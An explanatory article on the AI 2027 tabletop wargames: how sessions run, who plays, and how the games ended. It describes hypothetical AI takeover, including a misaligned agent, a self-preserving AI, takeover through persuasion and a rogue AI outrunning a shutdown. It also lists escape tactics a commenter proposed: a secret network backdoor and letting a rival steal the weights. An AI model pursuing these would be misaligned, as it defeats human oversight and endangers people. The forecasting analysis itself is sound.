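# The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 tabletop exercises

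## What the exercises are and who has taken part

The AI 2027 tabletop exercises are role-playing sessions in which 8 to 14 people spend about four hours acting out the arrival of superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. One person plays the US president, another China, another the chief executive of the leading AI company, and another the AIs. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, developed the exercises and runs them on request. The setting comes from AI 2027, a scenario the group published in April 2025 that gives dates for its events.

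The organisers run the sessions partly for their own benefit. They write on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page that the exercise has helped them and many players think about how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) might arrive. They also want to prepare other people. On a 2025 funding page on the donation site Manifund, the AI Futures Project complained that many influential people were barely paying attention to AGI. It said that even those working on the problem made foreseeable mistakes, such as underrating what a company can do with a model it keeps for internal use, or neglecting the US executive branch.

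A tabletop exercise is a simulation carried out by talking. Players take the roles of decision-makers in a crisis and say what they would do. A facilitator runs the session, plays any role that has no player, and tells the players what follows from their choices. Armed forces use the method to test plans against an opponent who can respond, and usually call it a wargame. The AI Futures Project also uses that word, along with the abbreviation TTX. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which NATO defence attachés worked through an imagined Arctic crisis and an AI system played the hostile state. Emergency planners use similar exercises to rehearse for pandemics. Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice applied the format to politics in five exercises, with 175 participants, on the premise that an authoritarian candidate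 had won the US presidency. An October 2024 forum post, *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, recommended his example to people worried about AI.

Games about AI already existed by then. A group of academics has been refining one, Intelligence Rising, since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Its players use cards and dice to act out a race between states and AI companies. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a series of games about AGI that the research institute has run. The AI Futures Project's organisers write on the front page of *AI 2027* that forecasting superhuman AI in 2027 is as impossible as forecasting a third world war in 2027, but still worth trying, for the same reason that the US military games out a war over Taiwan.

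### The organisers and their scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, was a governance researcher at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement even though he risked losing equity worth millions of dollars. Eli Lifland forecasts AI capabilities and in 2025 ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, then finishing a master's degree at Harvard, specialised in the production and use of AI chips. These four wrote the content of the scenario, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in livelier prose. Jonas Vollmer, the chief operating officer at the time, helped run the exercises. In December 2026, the AI Futures Project's team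 page did not list him, and it included tabletop exercises among the duties of Lauren Mangla, the managing director.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional composite of the leading American AI companies, which builds AIs mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its AI agents have made its algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. China gathers its researchers into one national effort and in February 2027 steals the weights of a model called Agent-2, the learned numbers that make up the model and let anyone who copies them run it. In March OpenBrain finishes Agent-3, the first superhuman coder, which can do any coding task the company's best engineer could, faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies. By the autumn Agent-4 is better than every human at AI research, but it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from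 those its developers meant to give it. The safety team finds evidence of this, though no proof, and a memo leaks to the press. A committee of ten executives and officials must then decide whether to freeze the model while China is two months behind. In the "race" ending they keep using it, and the AIs eventually wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending they return to AIs whose reasoning people can follow, which loses them a few months, and humanity survives. A session of the exercise normally starts in April 2027, after the theft, and leaves the ending to the players.

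### Where the exercises came from

Years before AI 2027, and before his organisation existed, Kokotajlo sketched a role-playing game in which the players are an AI that secretly wants to take over the world. He hoped, among other things, that watching machine-learning researchers and policy specialists play would help predict how the real scientists, chief executives and politicians would behave. A team then built the game out of a project he mentored at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field. Kokotajlo (2023) announced the finished game that May in *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*. The players jointly control one misaligned AI in the modern world, while a game master plays the humans who oppose it. In the same post he called scenario-writing "massively underrated" as a way to forecast and plan.

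In the later exercises a person still argues the AI's side, but most of the roles are human. It is a fair guess that these exercises grew out of The Treacherous Turn, though the organisers' own description of the exercise does not mention it. Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI is another possible source. His biography on the project's website describes that job only as scenario planning, so it is unclear whether he ran games there.

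The date of the first session is not public either. A commenter on the October 2024 forum post knew of at least two efforts to run exercises with decision-makers on AI takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at AI research to far beyond people at everything), but did not name them. One of them may have been the AI Futures Project's. The games were well established by the following spring. Kokotajlo discussed them at length as a way to prepare for AGI in an interview on The Win-Win Podcast, *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), released on 3 April 2025, the day the scenario appeared.

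### How many sessions

The organisers have given at least five different counts.

| Where the number stands | Number | What it covers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, front page of the scenario | "approximately 25" | exercises that informed the scenario | up to April 2025 |
| AI Futures Project, credits of the scenario | "more than a dozen", with "hundreds of different people" | exercises that informed the scenario | up to April 2025 |
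| AI Futures Project, description of the exercise | "over 30" | all sessions so far | undated |
| AI Futures Project, funding page, list of plans | "about 30" | all sessions so far | spring 2025 |
| AI Futures Project, funding page, opening summary | "about 35" | all sessions so far | 2025 |

Most of the differences arise because the counts date from different times. About 25 sessions informed the scenario, a few more followed in the weeks after publication, and the total later reached about 35. The two figures on the funding page probably differ because someone updated one and forgot the other.

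"More than a dozen" and "approximately 25" both describe the sessions behind the scenario, so dates do not explain the difference. Twenty-five is more than a dozen, but that would be an odd way to put it. The credits may be older than the front page, or their author may have left out early trials. If no session had more than 14 players and nobody played twice, it would take at least 15 full sessions to reach 200 people, whereas 25 sessions of 8 to 14 players offer between 200 and 350 seats. "Hundreds of different people" therefore fits better with 25, provided the early sessions were about as large as the present ones.

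### Who has played

The organisers say past players include congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they do not say how many came from each group.

A few players have identified themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, mentions in *AI 2027: Dwarkesh's Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander* (2025) that he took part with Liv Boeree, the poker champion who co-hosted the Win-Win interview. Mowshowitz had ties to the project. He commented on the website before its release, and he had ranked the project first in his round as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of its main donors. A member of Lightcone Infrastructure, the group that built the website, played in one of the games that preceded the scenario. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Kwa, who works on AI safety, have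 written about their sessions.

The participants are a rather close circle, partly because of how the organisers find them. In 2025 the organisers wrote that demand for the exercise had spread "solely by word of mouth from satisfied participants". People who hear about a game on superintelligence from a friend who enjoyed it probably already take fast AI progress seriously. The organisers also report "very positive reviews", and say that two people told them a session had led them to change their career path. This feedback probably comes from similar people, so it is good evidence that the exercise works on those who seek it out, but it is harder to say how a sceptical official would respond.

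In spring 2025 the organisers announced plans for several sessions in Washington for senior officials that May, and said that if these went well they might reach hundreds of people in the capital within the year. It is not documented whether the May sessions took place. Congressional staffers are on record as past players, but the organisers' list includes no senior officials or members of Congress. A later statement by the AI Futures Project on the donation site Every.org still describes exercises for decision-makers as in development.

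Confidentiality may account for some of these gaps. Policy meetings often run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was there. The organisers' description of the exercise does not mention the rule, and Mowshowitz names a fellow player, which the rule would ordinarily forbid. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in June 2025, is more in keeping with the rule because it identifies the other players only by their roles. When players are identified this way, an outsider can learn that "the president" signed a treaty or ordered a cyberattack, but not whether the person playing the president had ever worked in government. That background matters because a move by a former White House aide is better evidence about presidents than a move by a software engineer.

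The organisers could publish anonymous summaries without breaking confidentiality. They had said their blog would cover results from the exercises, but none of the posts listed there between June 2025 and January 2026 mentions such results in its title.

### Versions run by other people

Anyone who wants to host a session can fill in a form on the scenario's website, and the organisers offer to run it or let the host run it. Sessions run by hosts may not appear in any of the organisers' counts. In 2026 a Montréal community for AI safety, ethics and governance advertised a host-run session called *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* at Omega Labs. The hosts credit the AI Futures Project with building the exercise, though their game starts in January 2028.

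Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, changed the exercise far more. Its staff first ran the original "as is" to learn the mechanics. They then wrote a new scenario about animal welfare, tried it once, and revised it for 19 leaders of the animal movement who met in Warsaw in September 2025. The players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media. The game had four rounds and took three hours. Its story began in January 2029, with China exporting an AI-run caged-chicken farming system to parts of Africa. The staff thank Lifland and Vollmer, among others, for their help.

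The exercise went badly for the animals. In the first round, the American government banned cultivated meat by executive order. Campaigns against the Chinese system made little progress because chicken was cheap and plentiful. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. They had some success until the company had AGI and no longer needed them, and the government then ordered it to fire them. By the last round, the United States and China were close to war. One participant noted that the earlier trial had ended the same way, with great-power conflict pushing animal welfare aside.

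That repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because both games were derived from an exercise centred on a race between America and China. Sentient Futures wrote afterwards that if it ran the game again, it would steer players away from the AI race and towards animals. It described its starting scenario as an amateur forecast and its results as prompts for strategy rather than predictions. The group has published its materials for others to reuse.

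The AI Futures Project wanted its own game to reach a much larger audience. On the funding page, Austin Chen of Manifund commented that the exercise seemed costly to run because it needed an expert in-person facilitator, and he suggested a web version with language models or a commercial board game. Vollmer answered that the project was considering an online version for human players, another with language models, and a board game. In 2025 the project advertised for a developer with game design experience. Language models would play the other characters, so no facilitator would be needed, and the eventual goal was for millions of people to play through an AI takeoff. The project expected the result to look and feel very different from the tabletop exercise. Several people offered to help, including the makers of a single-player digital exercise described in *Rehearsing the Future*.

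There is no record of a finished online game. The project's team page of December 2026 mentions tabletop exercises but no online version, and no blog title up to January 2026 announces one. The organisers may have dropped the idea or still be working on it.

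## How a session is played

There appears to be no public rulebook for the exercise. One reader of *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* (2025), the organisers' advertisement for a developer, asked for a write-up because the published summary contained "precious little mechanical information". Outsiders' knowledge of the rules comes from the organisers' short description and from players' and hosts' accounts of particular sessions. Those sessions differed somewhat in how they worked.

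### The starting point

Players take over the scenario in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder. China is close behind. It has stolen the AI's weights and is running its own version, and AI is speeding up research on both sides.

The AI Futures Project starts the game in April 2027 because its members regard that as the last point in their scenario that is anything like a robust prediction. They trust the scenario that far partly because they think governments are unlikely to intervene in a big way before someone automates the work of a research engineer. They also doubt that any AI company will soon have security good enough to keep China out, and they think the race to AGI is getting tighter. After April 2027, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves, which are much harder to predict by reasoning alone.

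A drawback of this starting point is that players cannot test earlier events. Someone who thinks that Washington would have stepped in during 2026, or that the company would have stopped the theft, cannot try that out in the game.

The organisers' summary also differs slightly from the written scenario. The summary suggests that China has stolen the superhuman coder, but in the scenario China steals Agent-2, the predecessor of the superhuman coder, Agent-3. This leaves China a generation behind, whereas with Agent-3 it would have equally good software and lack only chips. At least one session was closer to the written scenario. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, played in November 2024 at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and described the game in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (2024). In his game, the American and Chinese AIs counted as the same technology, with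 China's slightly weaker at every stage.

The starting date has varied. Mowshowitz and Labenz played in different groups at The Curve. Mowshowitz writes in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024) that the takeoff happened in 2026, while Labenz puts it in 2027. Either one of them misremembered or the two groups used different dates. Labenz's game also began with a weaker AI that could do the everyday work of an office employee. The Montréal session of 2026, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, opens in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. It codes as well as the company's best engineers and matches human experts at a growing range of other tasks. The hosts do not explain the later date, but in 2026 a start in April 2027 may have felt too close. In all these versions, the players take over shortly before AI research starts to outpace the people doing it.

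### The roles

Fortune magazine reported in 2025 that people played the American president, the chief of staff, the branches of the American government, China, Taiwan and NATO. There were also parts for the leading AI company, the companies trailing it, the safety teams inside companies, the wider AI safety field, the press and public, and the AIs. The Montréal list is shorter: China, the American government, one leading AI company with its managers and safety staff, the press and public, and the AIs.

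When there are fewer players, the facilitator decides more. If nobody plays Taiwan, for example, the facilitator decides how Taiwan responds to a blockade. Some roles matter less than others. In Mowshowitz's game, the player for NATO and America's allies kept joking about how irrelevant those countries had made themselves.

Combining roles causes a problem because one player may decide both what one group does and how another reacts. In Labenz's game, one person played Anthropic, Google and Meta, while Labenz played the safety teams, the public and the press. He decided that some safety staff would resign and blow the whistle, and then decided how alarmed the public was. Another player might have made the public indifferent.

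The organisers told Labenz and the other players to do what their characters would do, not what they themselves would prefer. The Montréal hosts ask for the same and add that each actor should have only the knowledge and incentives it would have in reality. Players may therefore have to act against their own convictions. Mowshowitz worries a great deal about alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. But he was playing OpenAI, which he took to mean playing its chief executive, Sam Altman, so he gave alignment only as much attention as he thought Altman would, and felt he was, if anything, being generous. A player with a lower opinion of Altman would have run the company more recklessly, so a session partly reflects what its players already believe about the people they portray.

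A player can also change character halfway through. When the American AI companies merged into one national project, a die roll decided who would run it. Mowshowitz, who had been playing Altman, lost the roll and played Elon Musk for the rest of the game.

### The AI player

At the start of the game, the person playing the AIs rolls dice to determine the AIs' values. In Labenz's game the roll was secret, and nobody else knew whether the AI was benevolent or scheming until the end. Adler, who played the AI in his session, rolled badly for humanity. His character was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing right by people. The AIs in Mowshowitz's game had far better values, which he describes as technically "true morality".

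In a later session, the AI's goals were drawn from a set that included good, bad and mixed ones. Its goals in that game were to gain power, within some ethical limits, and to follow its developer's written rules. For those rules the players used the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The AI put principles such as human rights first, followed by the system prompt, which is the standing instructions an operator gives a model. So when a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt.

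The odds behind these rolls do not seem to be public, although they largely determine how often humanity survives. Mowshowitz thought misaligned AIs were far more likely in such a scenario than the ones his group got, and that his game would have ended badly with misaligned AIs. A player in another session called the game unrealistic because it had started with too optimistic a mix of values. An outsider who does not know the odds the organisers chose could therefore learn little about the real danger by counting the good and bad endings of many sessions.

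The other players can look for clues by questioning the AI player, and the safety teams can also run imaginary tests, for which the AI player supplies the results. In Labenz's game the AI passed every test, but the transcripts contained odd behaviour that nobody could explain, and the AI sometimes solved problems in ways people did not understand. Either a benign AI or one that was scheming carefully could have produced these results. Labenz decided that no experiment he could run in the time left would persuade him to go faster.

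The AI becomes more capable every round, including at training its successors, at the pace AI 2027 forecasts. Players can try to slow its progress. Labenz demanded speed limits on behalf of the safety teams, but the player for OpenAI refused, citing China. Someone also has to decide when the AI gains particular abilities, and Mowshowitz found that the timing of superhuman persuasion strongly affected how events unfolded. One later player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises.

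Adler acknowledged the main difficulty with his role: "I'm not actually a superintelligence." He thought his plans were probably all worse than those a real one would devise, and the gap should widen each round as the AI he is playing becomes more capable. Mowshowitz also thought the AIs were the hardest part to play.

Human players may miss strategies that a real AI might try. A commenter on the written scenario asked why Agent-4, with its developers about to catch it, did not plant a secret way back into the company's network, let a rival steal its weights, or quietly help the people who wanted to keep it running. One of the organisers conceded that these were plausible strategies, though perhaps risky ones, and said that nobody had tried them in the wargames and that the players might have lacked imagination. If the person playing the AI doesn't do something in an exercise, that is therefore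 poor evidence that a real AI would not do it.

The error can also favour the AI. A player cannot compose a superhuman argument, so they have to announce that the AI persuades the president, and the group then decides whether it succeeds. If everyone takes superhuman persuasion for granted, the AI will win debates without anyone hearing its arguments.

Readers have suggested having AI systems play the AIs, or giving the role to an online audience that could plan together. Either might produce more and better plans per turn than one person can, but neither would be a superintelligence.

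One person also has to represent a very large number of AIs. A critic argued that a few factions are a poor stand-in for the thousands or millions of AIs with different goals that the future will probably contain, because copies of one model behave differently under different instructions. In the game they were discussing, the AI player had set AIs with different system prompts against one another. The reply was that computing power is very unevenly distributed. The five largest groups of AIs in that game controlled roughly 90 per cent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people, so a handful of factions plus some minor troublemakers was a reasonable approximation. That answer is fair while a few companies own most of the chips, but it would be weaker if good models ran cheaply everywhere.

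### Turns and rulings

A turn takes about half an hour. Each one covered a few months in Adler's session, and the Montréal hosts allow for one to three months. A group in Munich planned ten-minute turns covering one month each. A four-hour session has room for at most eight half-hour turns, which would cover eight months to two years, or less if the facilitator's explanations take up time.

Because time is limited, players can't attend to everything. At one point in Mowshowitz's game, OpenAI tried to raise its worries about alignment with the president, but the person playing the president was busy with geopolitics and never responded. Mowshowitz enjoyed the realism of this. But a real president has staff to sort such messages, so the game may exaggerate how easily a warning gets lost.

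The Montréal hosts call the facilitator "Reality". When the outcome of a contested action is truly uncertain, the facilitator rolls dice. Labenz says that in his group, each player estimated the probability of an outcome, and a dice roll against the average estimate decided the result. When America and China went to war over Taiwan, the players put America's chances at roughly even, with estimates between about one third and two thirds.

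The following invented turn uses that method. In June 2027, the president orders a cyberattack on the data centre where China runs the stolen model.

1. The others respond. The head of the leading company offers its newest AI for the attack. The company's safety team objects that it has not finished testing the model. China's player says that its own AI has spent the past month strengthening the network, and the AI player says that the American AI will gladly help.
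2. The facilitator asks how likely the attack is to stop China's research for the rest of the turn. Six players answer 35, 45, 50, 60, 65 and 75 per cent, which averages 55.
3. The facilitator rolls a number from 1 to 100. Anything up to 55 means success. The roll is 71, so the attack fails.
4. The facilitator updates the world. China keeps its computers and discovers who attacked them, the AIs on both sides become more capable, and the next turn opens in July with an angry Chinese government.

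If the facilitator had set the odds alone and chosen 75 per cent, the same roll would have crippled the Chinese project. Averaging reduces this dependence on one person's judgement, because a player who raises an estimate by 30 points moves the average of six by only 5. It does not correct a mistaken belief about cyberattacks that everyone at the table shares. Players also have a reason to skew their estimates in their own side's favour, and none of the published accounts mentions a rule against it.

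The facilitator decides many outcomes without dice. When a player proposes something unexpected, the facilitator has a minute or so to decide what it leads to. One participant found this frustrating and wished for a simulation that could respond accurately to people's creative strategies, without depending on how fast the game master could improvise. The same person had played another designer's AI game, which lasted an hour and a half, and thought it had taught them about as much. The organisers do not seem to have replied publicly. Fixed rules for compute, money and military strength would make rulings more consistent, and a designer who tried that other game proposed something similar. But fixed rules also limit players to moves that the designer foresaw, and an exercise about unprecedented events needs room for surprises. A written record of the main rulings, with reasons, would at least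 let outsiders see which turning points came from the players and which from the facilitator. This would be especially useful for sessions run by other hosts, where the facilitator may know much less about AI or China than the organisers do.

Reports of a session's length differ. The organisers say four hours, which is how long Labenz's session took, and the Montréal hosts allow three to four. The participant who disliked the improvised rulings remembered more than six, which may have included a break or a long discussion afterwards. Most sessions end with the development of superintelligence. In Labenz's game, the players had made peace with China by then, and they turned over the cards showing what the AI's goals had been all along only afterwards.

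### Variants with a different government

In the standard game, players behave as they expect the real actors to behave. The organisers have also run versions in which one government is wiser than they expect it to be. In one of these, the US administration is very worried about AI, unusually competent, and determined to lead an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible.

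That version resembles Plan A, the strategy that Larsen, Dean and colleagues recommend in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). In Plan A, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also accept that they could destroy one another's computing power. The group says tabletop exercises informed the plan, so that version may have been a trial of it.

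In "Optimal China", the Chinese government is competent and worried about AI. It considers both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable, while the AI companies, the safety field and Europe act much as usual. The game begins about nine months before superintelligence. This late start is especially hard on a government that wants a treaty, because negotiating one takes longer than ordering a cyberattack.

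These versions serve a different purpose from the standard game. They show what a government might achieve if it tried hard, but give little evidence of whether it would try. Someone who played both found that they ended very differently, but the AI's goals, which are drawn for each game, also differed. To find out how much the outcome depends on which government seeks the pause, the organisers would need to run each version several times with the same AI goals. There is no public record that they have done so.

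## What happened in the games

According to the AI Futures Project, every session is different, but most end with the development of superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks. Some include an invasion of Taiwan, and in a few the fighting grows into a third world war. Governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and leave power to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others.

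There appears to be no public tally behind this summary. "Sometimes" could mean three games in thirty or fifteen, and the organisers do not give the share of games that humanity survives. According to the episode description for Kokotajlo's interview on The Win-Win Podcast, many of the games end "with one person taking over the world". The podcast's makers wrote that description to attract listeners, so it is weak evidence of how often games end this way. The organisers' summary does not mention this outcome, though a company that the government has left in charge might answer to a single chief executive. Most other information comes from players' accounts of individual games.

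### Two games at The Curve

On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz gave the fullest account of the game he played in November 2024. In the game, OpenAI kept its newest model to itself, so at first neither Congress nor the public knew how advanced AI had become. After the company refused to slow down, some safety staff stayed and others left to raise the alarm. Congress formed a committee that did little. Mass protests followed, and then bombings of data centres. None of this slowed the company down, and Labenz thought the violence might have made everything worse.

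Meanwhile, China had fewer chips than America, and its government could see that an American superintelligence would soon leave it helpless. Labenz compared China's position to Japan's after Japan lost its oil supply before the Pacific war. The two countries went to war over Taiwan, ships sank, and chip factories stopped working. The AI then told the American president that it would win the war if given control of the armed forces. The president saw no other choice and agreed.

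The AI soon gave America such a lead that everyone could see who would win. China still had nuclear weapons, but its player chose a face-saving peace. To get past the economic damage, the players assumed that the AIs would quickly work out how to build new chip factories. They learned only afterwards that the AI had been benign all along.

The president had therefore handed over the military without knowing the AI's goals. A hostile AI that behaved well until that moment could have received the same powers, so the happy ending depended on a dice roll at the start of the game.

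Mowshowitz also credited the dice for the good ending of the other game at the conference. He writes in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* that the players agreed on a pause towards the end, but that it was too loose to work and misaligned AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter one. He was surprised by how strongly events pushed people towards trusting the AIs. He attributes this to competition, since anyone who refuses to delegate to the AIs loses to someone who delegates. Unless everyone can agree to hold back, the AIs therefore only have to seem helpful.

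Two groups ended up relying on AIs they could not check, so this was probably more than one player's whim. But the groups were hardly independent, because they came from the same conference, played the same game, and happened to have AIs that gave nobody a reason to regret trusting them.

### Two attempts at a pause

One player took part in both variants in which a government is unusually wise. People won easily when the American government led the effort, because they managed to pause AI development, but the AIs won easily in "Optimal China".

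The player's explanation was bargaining power. If America proposes a pause and China refuses, America can carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China would do badly in that case, so it has reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the American-led game, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose America.

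When China asks for a pause, it has much less to bargain with. America has more computing power and more influence abroad, and expects to win without a deal. China can be ahead on safety and put all its resources into catching up on computing power, but this does not help if American leaders don't worry about an AI takeover.

With about nine months left and one to three months per turn, China also had only three to nine moves. Kokotajlo thought China could still have played more boldly, for instance by pressing for a deal early. He may be right, because one game shows only one way of playing China. A bolder player might have found something to offer, or a threat that America took seriously.

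Computing power also became more concentrated during the game. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same instructions and worked towards the company's goals. Their share of the world's AI population rose from about 20 per cent at the start to slightly more than 50 per cent at one point. In one phase, the company kept its best model private, far ahead of every other AI. In another, the public had access to AIs of the same quality. These AIs did not change the outcome, though one person familiar with the game thought they might have if there had been a pause.

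Later, conventional missile strikes destroyed many data centres. This made Taiwan more valuable, because each month of its chip production now added a larger share to the remaining stock. If the world's stock of chips equals two years of production, one month's output adds about 4 per cent. If strikes destroy three quarters of that stock, the same output adds about 17 per cent. The player pointed out that Taiwan could also become more valuable in this way without a war, if a much more efficient kind of AI required a new type of chip.

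The AIs won mainly by persuasion. Eventually, everyone with any power needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used every conflict between people to further their own goals. The player concluded that very persuasive AIs could effectively take over this way before they became superhuman at persuasion. Even an AI that obeys its developer's written rules could become dangerous, because people under its influence might rewrite the rules to suit it. The companies missed the problem because their safety tests mainly covered flagrant misconduct.

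The player thought real AIs might be less persuasive than that, which would make such an easy victory much less plausible. China would still be in a weak bargaining position, because that results from America's lead in chips and the American leaders' lack of concern.

### A shutdown that came too late

Another defeat took place in Washington. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, describes an exercise "based on AI 2027" with well-known AI thinkers and current or former government figures. The post does not name the organisers or give an exact date. The exercise may have been one of the sessions the AI Futures Project planned for officials in May 2025, or another host may have run it.

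In this game the AI turned against people so openly that nobody could miss the warning. Governments agreed to shut it down worldwide and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was already beyond their reach. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find a way to expand its power.

The defeat was therefore what the players forecast when time ran out. They did not play out the months in which the AI would have had to rebuild its power from a few computers, so the game does not show that an AI could do this. But it does raise a problem for plans that rely on a shutdown after a clear warning, because agreeing to act is of little use if carrying out the agreement takes too long.

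The shutdown also removed every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. The post's author wonders whether other AIs could have defeated it, but suspects that people might have had to let them act at superhuman speed with little supervision, which would mean handing them power to keep the rogue AI from taking it.

Adler's session in 2025 also raised the possibility of AIs fighting one another. About a dozen people took part, including players in the roles of the president and the chief of staff, and one man who represented the whole AI safety field. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team ran the game. Adler played a self-preserving AI, and a second AI was under Chinese control. He came away thinking that the main struggle might be among AIs, with people as bystanders.

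The standard game always includes a Chinese AI, so a session can show how people imagine rival AIs would treat each other, but it is not evidence that there will be exactly two strong AIs.

### What the outcomes can show

At least three of these games ended well for humanity and at least two ended badly. These results are a poor guide to the real odds because they depended so much on the set-up and the dice.

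| Outcome | What the game supplies | What players decide |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI improves each round at the pace of AI 2027 | whether to slow it down |
| Cyberattacks | a race in which China has just stolen an AI | whom to attack, and when |
| War over Taiwan | a China that is behind and short of chips | whether to fight, and when to stop |
| An AI that is good or bad for people | dice or a draw to choose its goals | how much power to give it before they know |
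| A pause | in two variants, a government that badly wants one | whether the other side agrees |

The arrival of superintelligence is the least informative result, because the AI improves every round even if the players do nothing. Someone who doubts that AI will advance so quickly can accept everything that happened in the games and still expect a different future. In *AI 2027: Dwarkesh's Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander*, even Alexander, who rewrote the scenario, gave only about a 20 per cent chance that things would move roughly that fast.

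The variants with a wise government also have a built-in assumption about what that government will do. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, which the American-led game resembles, as a verified deal between America and China to slow AI down. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the written Plan A scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". An American attempt at a pause in the similar game is therefore not a finding. China's agreement is more interesting, because its player could have refused.

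Other choices are informative in the same way. OpenAI's player rejected the speed limits, the president gave up control of the army, and China's player did not use nuclear weapons, though each could have chosen otherwise. These decisions show which arguments people find hard to resist when they have half an hour and a rival in the room, and "China will get there first" was one of them. But the players faced no real consequences if they chose badly. A real president might be much more cautious about giving an AI control of the armed forces, or less cautious if the country were losing a war.

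The kind of player may also affect the outcome. Mowshowitz wanted to see more games with national security professionals. He had been told that the one game with people somewhat like that was "rather hopeful in key ways", but he did not know whether other such groups would do as well. The Washington game, which also included people with government experience, ended in defeat. Two games, one of them known only secondhand, are too few to tell whether officials play differently from AI researchers.

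The organisers' expectations may also influence the results. Kokotajlo argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that racing to superintelligence could lead to a third world war or to AIs that nobody can control. A facilitator who believes this may find a player's escalation plausible and a player's compromise naive, and rule accordingly. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this happens. The organisers may have learned to expect such outcomes from the games, or they may have designed games that tend to produce them, or both.

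Repeating a game under fixed conditions would help show how often an outcome occurs, but it would take many sessions. If war broke out in three of ten games with the same set-up and comparable players, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would still run from about 7 to 65 per cent. The sessions so far have varied in their roles, starting dates and AI goals, so even a complete list of their endings would be harder to interpret than results from repeated games with the same set-up.

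### Two series with better records

The makers of Intelligence Rising, the game with cards and dice, have published much more about theirs. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Futures*, draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

Intelligence Rising has firmer rules than the AI 2027 exercise. In the version developed in 2019, two teams represent states and two represent technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among technologies that build on one another. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others are doing, and the facilitator then resolves all the choices at once. The game keeps numerical scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power. Players'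 research choices determine which technologies arrive, whereas in the AI 2027 exercise progress follows a forecast unless someone interferes.

Despite these differences, several patterns match. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that races between AI developers were destabilising and that cybersecurity was critical. International agreements also kept emerging, but it was often unclear whether they would hold, as with the loose pause in Mowshowitz's game.

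The two series differ more on what a good ending requires. Longterm Wiki's summary of the Intelligence Rising paper says that good futures almost always required cooperation between actors with strong incentives to compete. Labenz's game ended well after a war because the AI's good values made cooperation unnecessary. If the dice had produced a hostile AI, that game would probably have supported the Intelligence Rising finding.

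The paper is based on the judgements of the game's three senior facilitators, not on a statistical study of outcomes. An expert in drawing out people's judgements led them through a structured review of what they had learned. Facilitators who have watched dozens of games can notice patterns that a player in one session would miss, but they may also remember the dramatic games best. Three of the paper's authors had helped develop the game, whose main purpose is teaching. Still, the paper gives its research questions and method, so readers can judge where its conclusions come from, which they can't do with the AI Futures Project's one-paragraph summary.

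RAND's Day After AGI exercises are narrower. Participants play senior American security officials advising the president during a crisis. Each exercise ends with their recommendation, so it cannot show who would win a war or whether an AI would take over.

In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, the officials learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for help. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Similarly, the outcome of the two pause games depended heavily on whether American leaders took the danger of a takeover seriously.

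RAND's participants spent much of their time trying to judge whether the claims about AGI were true and how long any advantage would last. Players in the AI 2027 exercise mostly avoid this problem because they know from the game's premise that AI is about to take off. Real officials may not be certain of this and could lose months arguing about it. The AI 2027 games may therefore make governments look quicker to act than they would be.

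The Robot Insurgency scenario, in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack, is closer to the Washington game. In the four runs that RAND reported in October 2025, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. They also thought that if an AI was responsible, it might have spread too far for an effective response, and they wanted a detailed plan in place before any such crisis. The Washington players acted too late even though they knew what they were fighting.

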